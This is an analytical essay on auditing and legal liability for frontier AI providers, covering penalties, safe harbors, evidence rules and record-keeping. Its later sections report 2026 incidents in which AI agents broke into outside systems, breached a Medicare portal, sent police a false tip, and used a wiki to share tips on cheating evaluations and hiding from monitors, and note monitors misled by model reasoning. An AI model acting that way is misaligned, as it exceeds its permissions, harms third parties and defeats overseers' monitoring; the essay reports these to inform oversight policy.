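Audits of frontier AI should similarly have strict rules on scope and reporting but give auditors more freedom in choosing tests. Every report could use the same format to state the versions examined, the sample sizes, the requests that the provider refused and the expiry date. A small set of common tests would allow rough comparisons between companies, and each auditor could add secret tests of its own. Providers would soon learn to do well on the common tests, but the secret ones would help show how much of the improvement was real. If a model refused 98% of dangerous requests on the common tests but only 80% of equally difficult requests on the secret ones, readers should put little trust in the 98% figure.

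An oversight body could also test the standard itself by giving two auditors the same evidence and comparing their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues list agreement between auditors as one measure of quality. If competent auditors often disagree, the standard is probably too loose. But auditors with the same checklist may agree and both be wrong, so it would still be useful to plant faults and check whether auditors find them.

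## Legal liability of providers and auditors

Access rights and auditing standards have little effect on a provider that finds it cheaper to break them and pay the penalty. Suppose a provider saves G by neglecting a duty, the state discovers and proves the violation with probability p, and the penalty is F. Neglect is unprofitable only if

p × F > G.

F can include lost customers as well as fines. (The earlier example of random checks needed a fine of only 3G, because a provider caught lying also lost its gain. A provider that skimps on testing usually keeps the money.)

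### What the Illinois penalties deter

If Illinois detects half of all violations, its maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation deters only violations that save less than $500,000, which is 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that needs an audit. For a repeat violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million and the limit is $1.5 million. In the example near the start, an extra month of security testing cost $2 million. The penalty for a first violation could not make a provider pay for that month even if detection were certain, and the penalty for a repeat violation would do so only if the chance of detection were above two in three.

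More inspectors would not solve this, because the first penalty would be at most $1 million even if detection were certain. The agency that administers the Act can at least charge large developers fees to cover its costs, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The penalties work better against violations that are easy to see. Skipping the annual audit is a violation, and everyone will notice a missing audit because the developer has to publish a summary of it. If a basic audit costs $500,000, the threat of a $1 million penalty is enough to make a developer buy one, but not to make it pay for a better one. (The state might count the missing summary as a further violation, which would raise the total.)

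### Harms larger than the company

The economist Steven Shavell published the standard comparison of liability and regulation in 1984. Under liability, a company decides for itself how careful to be and pays for harm after it happens, while under regulation the state requires particular precautions in advance. Shavell thought two considerations generally favor liability. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and what it would cost to reduce them, and courts deal only with the cases in which harm occurs, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone.

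Two other factors favor regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may never be sued, for instance because the harm is spread thinly over many people or is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation.

Inability to pay is a serious problem for AI because the worst harms could exceed the value of any company. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. It is worth 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, to society. But if the provider can lose at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, the precaution is worth only 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, to the provider, which will not take it. With W for the most that the provider can lose, the condition for taking a precaution is

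Δp × min(H, W) > c.

In this case, the provider would need to have at least $100 billion to lose. This assumes that victims always sue and win. Some do not, so the real incentive is weaker.

Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a provider, the provider also has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. If a disaster has a 3% chance of happening and a shutdown system would cut the damage from $200 billion to $100 billion, the system is worth $3 billion to society but nothing to the provider's shareholders, who would lose everything either way.

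A fine for leaving out the precaution can work where liability fails, because the expected fine only has to exceed what the company saves. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine would have to be above $4 billion, which a company with $50 billion could pay. A $4 billion fine is 4,000 times Illinois's cap for a first violation. The regulator would also have to know that the precaution exists and is worth requiring. Shavell expected regulators to lack this knowledge, but audits could supply some of it.

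Liability could be the main way to deter smaller harms, such as an injury to one patient, if the patient can prove what went wrong. A provider can easily pay for such an injury, and it probably knows better than a regulator how to prevent it.

### What fines and audits add to commercial pressure

Providers have some reason to invest in safety even without legal penalties, because customers will pay more for a model that doesn't damage their reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider can pay for extra safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for training that helps only itself.

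Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees.

In Tsoy's model, the cost of accidents falls with the amount of safety training n as b/n^β, where b is the cost without extra training and β is how quickly training helps. An agency that does some of its own training brings the total to

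n = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of training and A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. If β is 1 and higher fines double b, training rises by 41% and accidents fall by 29%. Fines therefore help, but with diminishing returns.

A compulsory audit of the provider may not improve safety, because agencies can respond by cutting their own safety training. Suppose each agency wants training worth 100 units to it, and the provider supplies 40, so the agency adds 60. If an audit forces the provider up to 70, the agency cuts its own contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. Safety improves only if the required minimum is above 100. An outside audit can cause the same kind of offset in a provider's internal team. The audit may still save money, because one provider's training replaces duplicate work at many agencies.

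Fines and strict audit requirements also reduce profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risk, so the model applies to everyday errors such as bad advice. It doesn't show how well an audit works when the provider hides the evidence.

### Whether the provider or the user should pay

Holding an AI provider liable can make its customers less careful. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) considers an expert, such as a physician, who uses an AI system and can check its answer with some effort. The provider can spend money on accuracy, but the expert can't see how much it spends.

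If a physician who uses a company's technology is liable for errors, the physician has the right incentive to check, but the company has too little reason to improve its product. If the company is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the physician checks less. De Chiara, Manna and Singh conclude that users should be liable only when liability makes them check and their checking is critical. As the technology becomes more reliable, checking matters less and the case for making the company liable gets stronger.

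They also consider making the company pay only if the physician checked the answer. That would give both the company and the physician a reason to be careful, but a court would have to be able to establish whether the physician had checked.

Their result depends on the company's safety investment being hidden. They cite Hay and Spier, who found that holding only users liable is enough if users can afford to pay and can see how much manufacturers invest in safety, presumably because users would then refuse to buy unsafe products. A reliable audit would make that investment more visible, so it could replace some of the provider's liability for everyday harms. An unreliable audit would make users think they could see the investment when they couldn't.

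### Auditors as gatekeepers

Legal scholars call auditors "gatekeepers" because they can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains that scholars broadly agree on the importance of an auditor's reputation but disagree about what liability should add to it.

Some favor public supervision of auditors combined with a negligence rule, under which an auditor pays only if its work fell below a reasonable standard. Others point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and argue for strict liability, under which an auditor pays for a false report however careful it was. They would usually cap the auditor's liability.

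Strict liability is attractive when providers can hide information, because it gives auditors a strong reason to insist on complete records and to refuse to sign without them. They would have to pay even for faults the provider concealed. Auditors would also charge more to audit a provider with suspicious gaps in its files. Langenbucher cites Assaf Hamdani's argument that such fees could eventually keep misbehaving companies out of the market.

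But auditors can go bankrupt too. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a provider hides a fault that later causes $1 billion in harm. A strictly liable auditor that could pay in full would expect to lose $1 million on each audit and would add that to its fee. A specialist firm with $20 million in assets would expect to lose only $20,000, which would hardly change how it worked. Making auditors risk more money would mostly discourage people from starting audit firms.

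A cap on damages has a similar effect. In the earlier example, hiding a fault was more profitable for the auditor than reporting it unless the penalty was at least $60 million. If the law capped damages at $10 million and nothing else were at stake, the auditor would do better to stay silent. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for taking away the provider's right to choose its auditor.

Langenbucher argues that strict liability should not be carried over from finance to AI, contrasting finance's "rule-bound world" with AI's "state in flux". Accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules, but two competent AI auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. A court would therefore often struggle to decide whether an AI auditor's report was false. Langenbucher would rely more on official accreditation, independence rules and public disclosure of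 auditors' testing methods.

A negligence rule is hard to apply because the profession has not agreed on a standard against which a court could judge an auditor. Detailed standards for AI audits would make auditors easier to sue, which might be one of the standards' main benefits. Until they exist, a sensible compromise would be to hold auditors liable only for gross negligence and deliberate falsehood, roughly the rule the European Union adopted for credit rating agencies in 2013. Under such a rule, an auditor could be liable for never asking for the test logs, but not for being skillfully deceived by a provider.

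Some support for auditor liability comes from industry. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote that auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The groups, which were then opposing California's auditor registration bill, also wanted auditors to have a duty to keep companies' secrets.

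### Safe harbors for audited companies

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets some condition, such as passing an audit. This protection would encourage companies to volunteer for audits. A provider that expected to pay $10 million a year in damages would buy a $1 million audit if it protected the provider from most of those claims. The provider might also be more open with the auditor if the findings could not be used against it in court.

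A safe harbor may lead the provider to neglect anything the auditor doesn't check. If the safe harbor is complete, the provider's share of the harm (s in the formula near the start) falls to zero, and no precaution beyond the audit's requirements is worth its cost to the provider.

The March 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let private organizations chosen by the Attorney General certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense against claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

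Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee strongly criticized this defense in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), because it would have protected the companies and people who used a certified product as well as its developer. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Companies that used certified products would have had a reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would make it harder to show that they had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers would also have competed for clients, perhaps by lowering their standards, and the only sanction for a bad certifier would have been the loss of its designation.

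In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model took due care, which the victim could rebut with evidence to the contrary. The presumption was removed from the bill in early 2026. Under the final law, as reproduced by CalMatters, an audit that follows an officially identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm.

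To see how much the wording matters, suppose a precaution costs the provider $8 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm, but certifiers don't check for it. The chances of recovery below are invented.

| Legal effect of the audit or certificate | Chance that victims recover | Liability the provider avoids by taking the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $12 million | Yes |
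| Complete defense (March 2025) | 0% | None | No |
| Rebuttable presumption (April 2025) | 30% | $6 million | No |
| Relevant evidence (final law) | 50% | $10 million | Yes |

The Consumer Attorneys of California said courts could already let a company argue that following a good standard showed due care, and the final law is close to that. It gives companies only a weak incentive to get audited, but it also does little harm.

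A safe harbor is probably easiest to justify for catastrophes. Liability already gives providers too little reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster, so the public would lose less by trading some of that liability for a demanding audit. SB 813's original defense also covered ordinary injuries, for which liability works fairly well. A better safe harbor could also remove all protection from a provider that withheld a relevant record from its auditor. This would give providers a reason to disclose, for example, a bad result from the fifth run of a test.

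Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors that would protect good-faith auditing and safety research if auditors follow established best practices. They warn against a "liability gap", in which the law protects both an audited provider and its auditor, and victims might have nobody to sue.

### Insurers as private monitors

An insurer that covers a provider's accidents loses money when they happen, so it has a reason to check the provider's safety. It can charge careless providers more, refuse to cover unaudited models, or choose the auditor itself. An auditor chosen by the insurer would have less reason to please the provider.

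Insurance can also make the provider less careful, which is why insurers use deductibles. Insurers that can't tell careful providers from careless ones may lose the careful ones, just as good cars leave the market in Akerlof's model of used-car sales.

Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests promptly and to require frontier companies that sell to the government to carry explicit AI coverage. Even then, insurers are unlikely to cover a $200 billion disaster in full, so they would have limited reason to look for its causes.

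### How liability can reward ignorance

Liability can discourage testing if a company is more likely to pay for risks it knew about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault that will cause $50 million in harm unless the provider fixes it for $20 million. A free test would reveal the fault. If courts always make a provider pay for a fault it knew about, but only one time in five for a fault it didn't, the provider compares two expected costs:

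- If it tests, it fixes any fault it finds, at an average cost of 10% × $20 million = $2 million.
- If it doesn't test, it pays average damages of 10% × 20% × $50 million = $1 million.

The provider therefore refuses a free test that would save society $3 million on average. If it had to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the fault, skipping the test would cost it $5 million, so it would run the test.

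An engineer's written warning helps the company fix a fault, but it also helps a victim's lawyer prove that the company knew about it. Executives may therefore prefer to hear about dangers in conversation rather than in writing. They may also prefer a shallow audit, because a thorough one produces a written list of faults.

American law leaves some doubt about how much a provider's knowledge matters. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that claims about services usually depend on whether the company was negligent, that is, failed to take reasonable care. Claims about defective products usually fall under strict liability, where the company's care is irrelevant, although courts sometimes examine a product's design much as they would in a negligence case. Software has features of both products and services. Strict liability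 is easier for an injured person to establish in one respect, because they don't have to prove how careful the company was, which is mostly hidden.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European Union law goes further in removing the incentive for providers to stay ignorant of defects. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, regardless of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a provider that never ran a well-known test can't use its own ignorance as a defense.

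The Directive also lets an injured person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who might otherwise receive large volumes of logs. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company may try to rebut this presumption.

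Under this presumption, courts treat a company's silence as a bad sign, as Grossman and Milgrom expected suspicious buyers to do. Suppose a test record would give the victim a 90% chance of winning a $10 million claim, compared with 30% without it. If the court draws no conclusion from the missing record, withholding it saves the company $6 million on average. If the presumption raises the victim's chance without the record to 85%, withholding it saves only $500,000. A company with a favorable record has a strong incentive to produce it.

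Dye's exception also applies here, because the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company may be able to avoid the presumption if it never made the record, or deleted it before anyone sued. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. That helps victims whose evidence is hard to interpret, but those with almost no evidence may struggle to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

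Companies know that more of their files could be used in court. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to review how long they keep documents and warns that many EU countries don't protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. A company could respond by organizing its safety records better or by keeping fewer of them.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into could not claim under it.

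The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Older products stay under the old rules unless they receive a substantial enough update, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Providers release and change models so often that the old rules should soon matter little for the most popular ones. For products the Directive covers, a manufacturer that still controls its software can also be liable for failing to provide necessary safety updates.

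Each EU country also has to write the Directive into its own law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while 12 other countries had draft legislation. People in countries that miss the deadline will probably have to rely mainly on existing law for a while.

### Destroyed evidence in American courts

American courts can also hold missing evidence against a company, but the harshest sanctions for losing electronic records require proof of intent. The main federal provision is Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, quoted in *Rule 37(e) Today* (2016). It applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair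 the damage. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of it.

Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts applied a stricter rule, under which negligence could be enough for an adverse inference, according to the *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). Negligence may still be enough for physical evidence. But nearly all the evidence about an AI model is electronic, and judges can't use state law or their general powers to get around the current rule, as *Amended Rule 37(e)* points out.

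Suppose a provider has a log that would expose it to $100 million in damages, and the victims can't win without it. If the provider deletes the log, there is a 50% chance that the victims discover the deletion and a 20% chance that they can then prove intent, so the provider faces a severe sanction only 10% of the time. Even if the court awards the full $100 million, deletion costs the provider $10 million on average and saves it $100 million. By the condition at the start of this section, the sanction would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the provider.

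The duty to preserve evidence begins only when a party is involved in a lawsuit or should anticipate one. A provider that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone complains, usually hasn't broken this rule. A court can order it to stop deleting them once a lawsuit begins, but by then the most useful logs may be gone. The EU's presumption doesn't require proof of intent, so it more strongly deters providers from withholding records they have. Neither rule does much to make providers create records.

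It can be hard to establish what records and tools a provider has, as a current dispute shows. In July 2026, *The New York Times* and other news organizations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI in their copyright lawsuit. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles. These are allegations, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). If the judge applies Rule 37(e) to the deleted logs, the news organizations will have to prove intent to get the harshest sanctions.

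The news organizations say that an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony contradicted what the company had told them about its ability to search. They got that testimony only after more than two years of litigation and with a court's power to compel witnesses, which a private auditor does not have.

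## Evaluation and deployment data that only the provider holds

A provider's records can be accurate, in that events happened as recorded, but incomplete because relevant events are missing. In the earlier example of the pathogen test, an auditor could repeat the four reported runs, get the same scores and still not know about the fifth run.

Auditors check a record's accuracy by looking for evidence of the event it describes. A financial auditor who doubts a sale in a company's books, for example, can look for proof that the goods left the warehouse. Checking completeness works in the opposite direction, from an event to its record. An auditor who suspects that a company has left out a debt can go through the payments it made in the weeks after year-end and check what each one was for.

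An auditor therefore needs evidence of events from outside the audited records to check whether those records are complete. At an AI company, there is often no such evidence.

### Confirmation from a second party

External confirmation gives financial auditors a strong check on accuracy. The auditor writes to the company's bank, and the bank sends the balance directly to the auditor. The company authorizes the request but should not handle the letters. The Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America disowned a forged letter confirming that a Parmalat subsidiary had almost €4 billion on deposit. The auditors had reportedly let Parmalat's own mail service carry their request.

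Confirmation is less useful for checking that a company's records are complete. A bank can list every account and loan the company has with it, but the auditor has to know which banks to ask.

Outsiders hold some records of what AI providers and their systems do. The owner of a website may have logs of an AI agent's visits, an outside evaluator has transcripts of the tests it ran, and a cloud company knows how much computing power a provider rented. But if a provider runs a safety test on its own computers and discards the result, or an AI agent working inside the company deletes files on its network, probably no outsider has a record of it. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

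### Four ways evidence goes missing

| What happened to the evidence | What an auditor could notice | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The provider never recorded it | Systems with logging switched off | What those systems did |
| The provider deleted it on schedule | A deletion policy, and no records older than the limit | What the deleted records contained |
| The provider withheld it | A skipped run number, or a mention in a message or interview | The record's existence, if there is no such clue |
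| The provider altered it | A mismatch with a backup or another party's copy | The change itself, if there is no second copy |

Scheduled deletion is the easiest of these to notice but hard to interpret. A provider may delete logs after 30 days to protect its users, save money or have less to hand over in a lawsuit, and the policy looks the same in each case.

Altered records are easier to catch when a provider changes only part of the evidence. If it raises a score in a summary but leaves the transcripts unchanged, an auditor can recalculate the score from them. If it also edits the transcripts, the auditor would need an older copy for comparison.

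An auditor can test whether a provider's logs are missing events by triggering some events itself. For example, it could send a model 50 messages that should each set off a misuse alert, then look for the alerts in the log. If all 50 are there, it can be 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 6% of such messages. But this only tests the logging software, because a provider that removes embarrassing alerts by hand would have no reason to remove the auditor's.

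Withholding is the hardest to detect, because the record may be intact and the auditor may never learn it exists. An honest provider can also fail to produce a record it doesn't know it has.

### Who found the incidents of 2026

In several incidents this year, AI agents acted on outside computer systems without permission. What outsiders could learn about them depended heavily on who had the records.

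| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed it | Whose records revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic's |
| Agents tunneled through a web-scanning service | From 6 March at the latest | Outside researchers, by September | The scanning service's |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | Until June | The wiki's moderators, then outside researchers | The wiki's |
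| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI's |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, about two months later | Anthropic's |
| Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a British test | By early August | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI's |

In the Medicare case, the victim depended almost entirely on the provider for information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after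 a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI emailed the agency about the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI's review took up to 54 days to document the breach, and the company then took at least another 29 to send the email.

Services Australia could test its own portal, and by 15 September it had confirmed that the vulnerability was real. It was much less able to check what the agent had done. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. This is reassuring only if the review covered everything the agent did. The agency may have had server logs to compare with OpenAI's account, but OpenAI had the agent's transcript.

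In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of the first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. A deadline could have shortened the 29 days between detection and disclosure but not the 54 days before detection, because a provider can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

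A reporting deadline also has to run from the day the provider learns of an incident, which outsiders may not know. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, to share tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. The agents made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

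Outsiders could work out much of what happened because the wiki's edits were public. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced visits to the wiki back to OpenAI and found that the agents stopped abruptly after them. This suggests roughly when the company knew, which otherwise only OpenAI could have disclosed.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also relied on a third party's public records. Agents had used urlquery.net, a web security service, to get around limits on their internet access. Its records showed agent activity at least two months before the previously known incidents, as well as three attempts to hack public data providers, including one against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The agent that breached the Medicare portal had failed to get non-public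 data from the same institute about two days earlier, so there may have been more than one attempt against the institute.

A week later the group (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported more cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They drew partly on a Portuguese web archive and found failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. They found no case in these records where agents reached information that wasn't already public.

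The researchers were lucky that the agents went through services with public records. An agent that contacts a website directly may leave traces only in the private logs of the website and the provider. Even when records are public, they don't always show whose agent was involved. Cable, Chiu and colleagues could link only some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

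### What Anthropic found in its own files

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes behavior the company observed in its own tests and internal work. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

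It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, a reader cannot ask the organizations whether the description is correct, as an auditor would ask a bank to confirm a company's records.

The police tip is an exception because the police had a copy of it all along, though they needed Anthropic to tell them where it came from. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved homicide with an invented tip that began "I may have information regarding this case". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police confirmed the tip was dated 18 July and said it had been flagged as spam. The police called the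 two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's more serious incidents show that a provider can overlook evidence in its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which included evidence of a fourth incident, from January. Staff had found them in August while collecting files for an investigation by METR.

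Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing its files for outside review, before METR had investigated anything. This is some evidence that outside review can make records more complete even when nobody suspects the provider of lying. But the scope of the review matters. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. Nolan reports that when OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach, it limited them to roughly the week around the breach. That excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued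 after the week ended. Investigators with a week of records can check the provider's account of that week, but not whether anything similar happened at other times.

Even a complete set of accurate transcripts can mislead readers. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident because the same reasoning misled them. An auditor who uses AI to search millions of transcripts could make the same mistake.

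AISI was in a better position because it ran its own test, so it did not need to ask Anthropic how many runs there had been. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI published a report on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

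### How an Illinois developer can keep the only copy

Under Illinois's new law, state officials would probably not have heard about most of these incidents. The law limits "critical safety incidents" to four categories. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents that used the German wiki to share tips for hiding from monitors might qualify, but the developer would be the first to judge whether they did.

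Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. A group like the Nightingale collective could submit thousands of wiki edits with no assurance that anyone would look at them.

The annual audit could also uncover such events, but it may leave no evidence outside the company because the developer can forbid the auditor to keep notes or copies. The developer doesn't have to keep the underlying data either.

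Suppose an auditor reads 300 misuse alerts on the developer's premises in March 2028, reports no exceptions and leaves without notes. In April the developer's software deletes the alerts on schedule. If the Attorney General asks a year later whether any of them concerned a bioweapon, nobody can check. If the developer had instead saved the alerts, it could check, but officials would have to trust that it had produced all 300 unaltered.

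Accountants who audit companies listed in the United States must keep their working papers for seven years, so some of the evidence survives outside the company. The Illinois Act doesn't require the auditor to keep even its own report.

### The ChatGPT logs

A court can order a provider to stop deleting records. In May 2025, in the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* and other news organizations brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it, so the order mainly affected users who had deleted conversations. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise customers or to business customers whose contracts ruled out storage.

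The news organizations worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order to save deleted conversations forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, and that it might conflict with European privacy law. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. The parties later agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted conversations stopped on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep what it had already saved for the case.

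In a separate dispute over what the news organizations could see, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give them 20 million conversations, randomly selected from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused, partly because conversations without copied material could still bear on OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

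Wang's decision is also sensible because, with only the conversations that OpenAI's search picked out, the news organizations could not have calculated how common copying was or checked whether the search worked.

But a random sample represents only the conversations that survive. All the conversations in this one date from before the preservation order, and those that OpenAI had already erased by May 2025 could not be in it. Let r be the true share of conversations that involve some misconduct, a the fraction of those that survive deletion, and b the fraction of all other conversations that survive. The share an investigator will see is

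r × a / [r × a + (1 − r) × b].

Suppose 1% of conversations involved getting around a paywall, and users deleted half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Then r is 0.01, a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, so only 0.56% of the surviving conversations show the behavior. With 20 million conversations, the margin of error is a few thousandths of a percentage point, but the investigator's estimate is about 44% too low. A larger sample would not correct this error. The same formula applies when a provider deletes its own bad results more often than its good ones.

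### Which records providers must keep

European privacy law pushes providers to delete personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and people can often demand erasure. The regulation makes exceptions for legal claims and for duties under EU or national law. A voluntary audit, such as one under the White House accord, doesn't create such a duty. The company could argue that it has another legitimate reason to keep the data, but it would have to justify keeping it.

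Rules that require AI companies to keep records mostly cover documents about the evidence.

| Rule | What the provider must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years after release |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, once those duties apply | Automatic logs under the provider's control | At least 6 months |
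| Illinois Act, from 2028 | The unredacted audit report | Deployment plus 5 years |
| Illinois Act and California's SB 53 | Text redacted from published documents | 5 years |

None of these rules clearly requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep the full transcripts of its safety tests. The European Code comes closest, since signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports to the AI Office. If one transcript in 100 shows a serious failure, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including one.

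The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for the life of the model plus five years. The governor and legislators then agreed to rewrite the Act based on California's SB 53, which has no such requirement.

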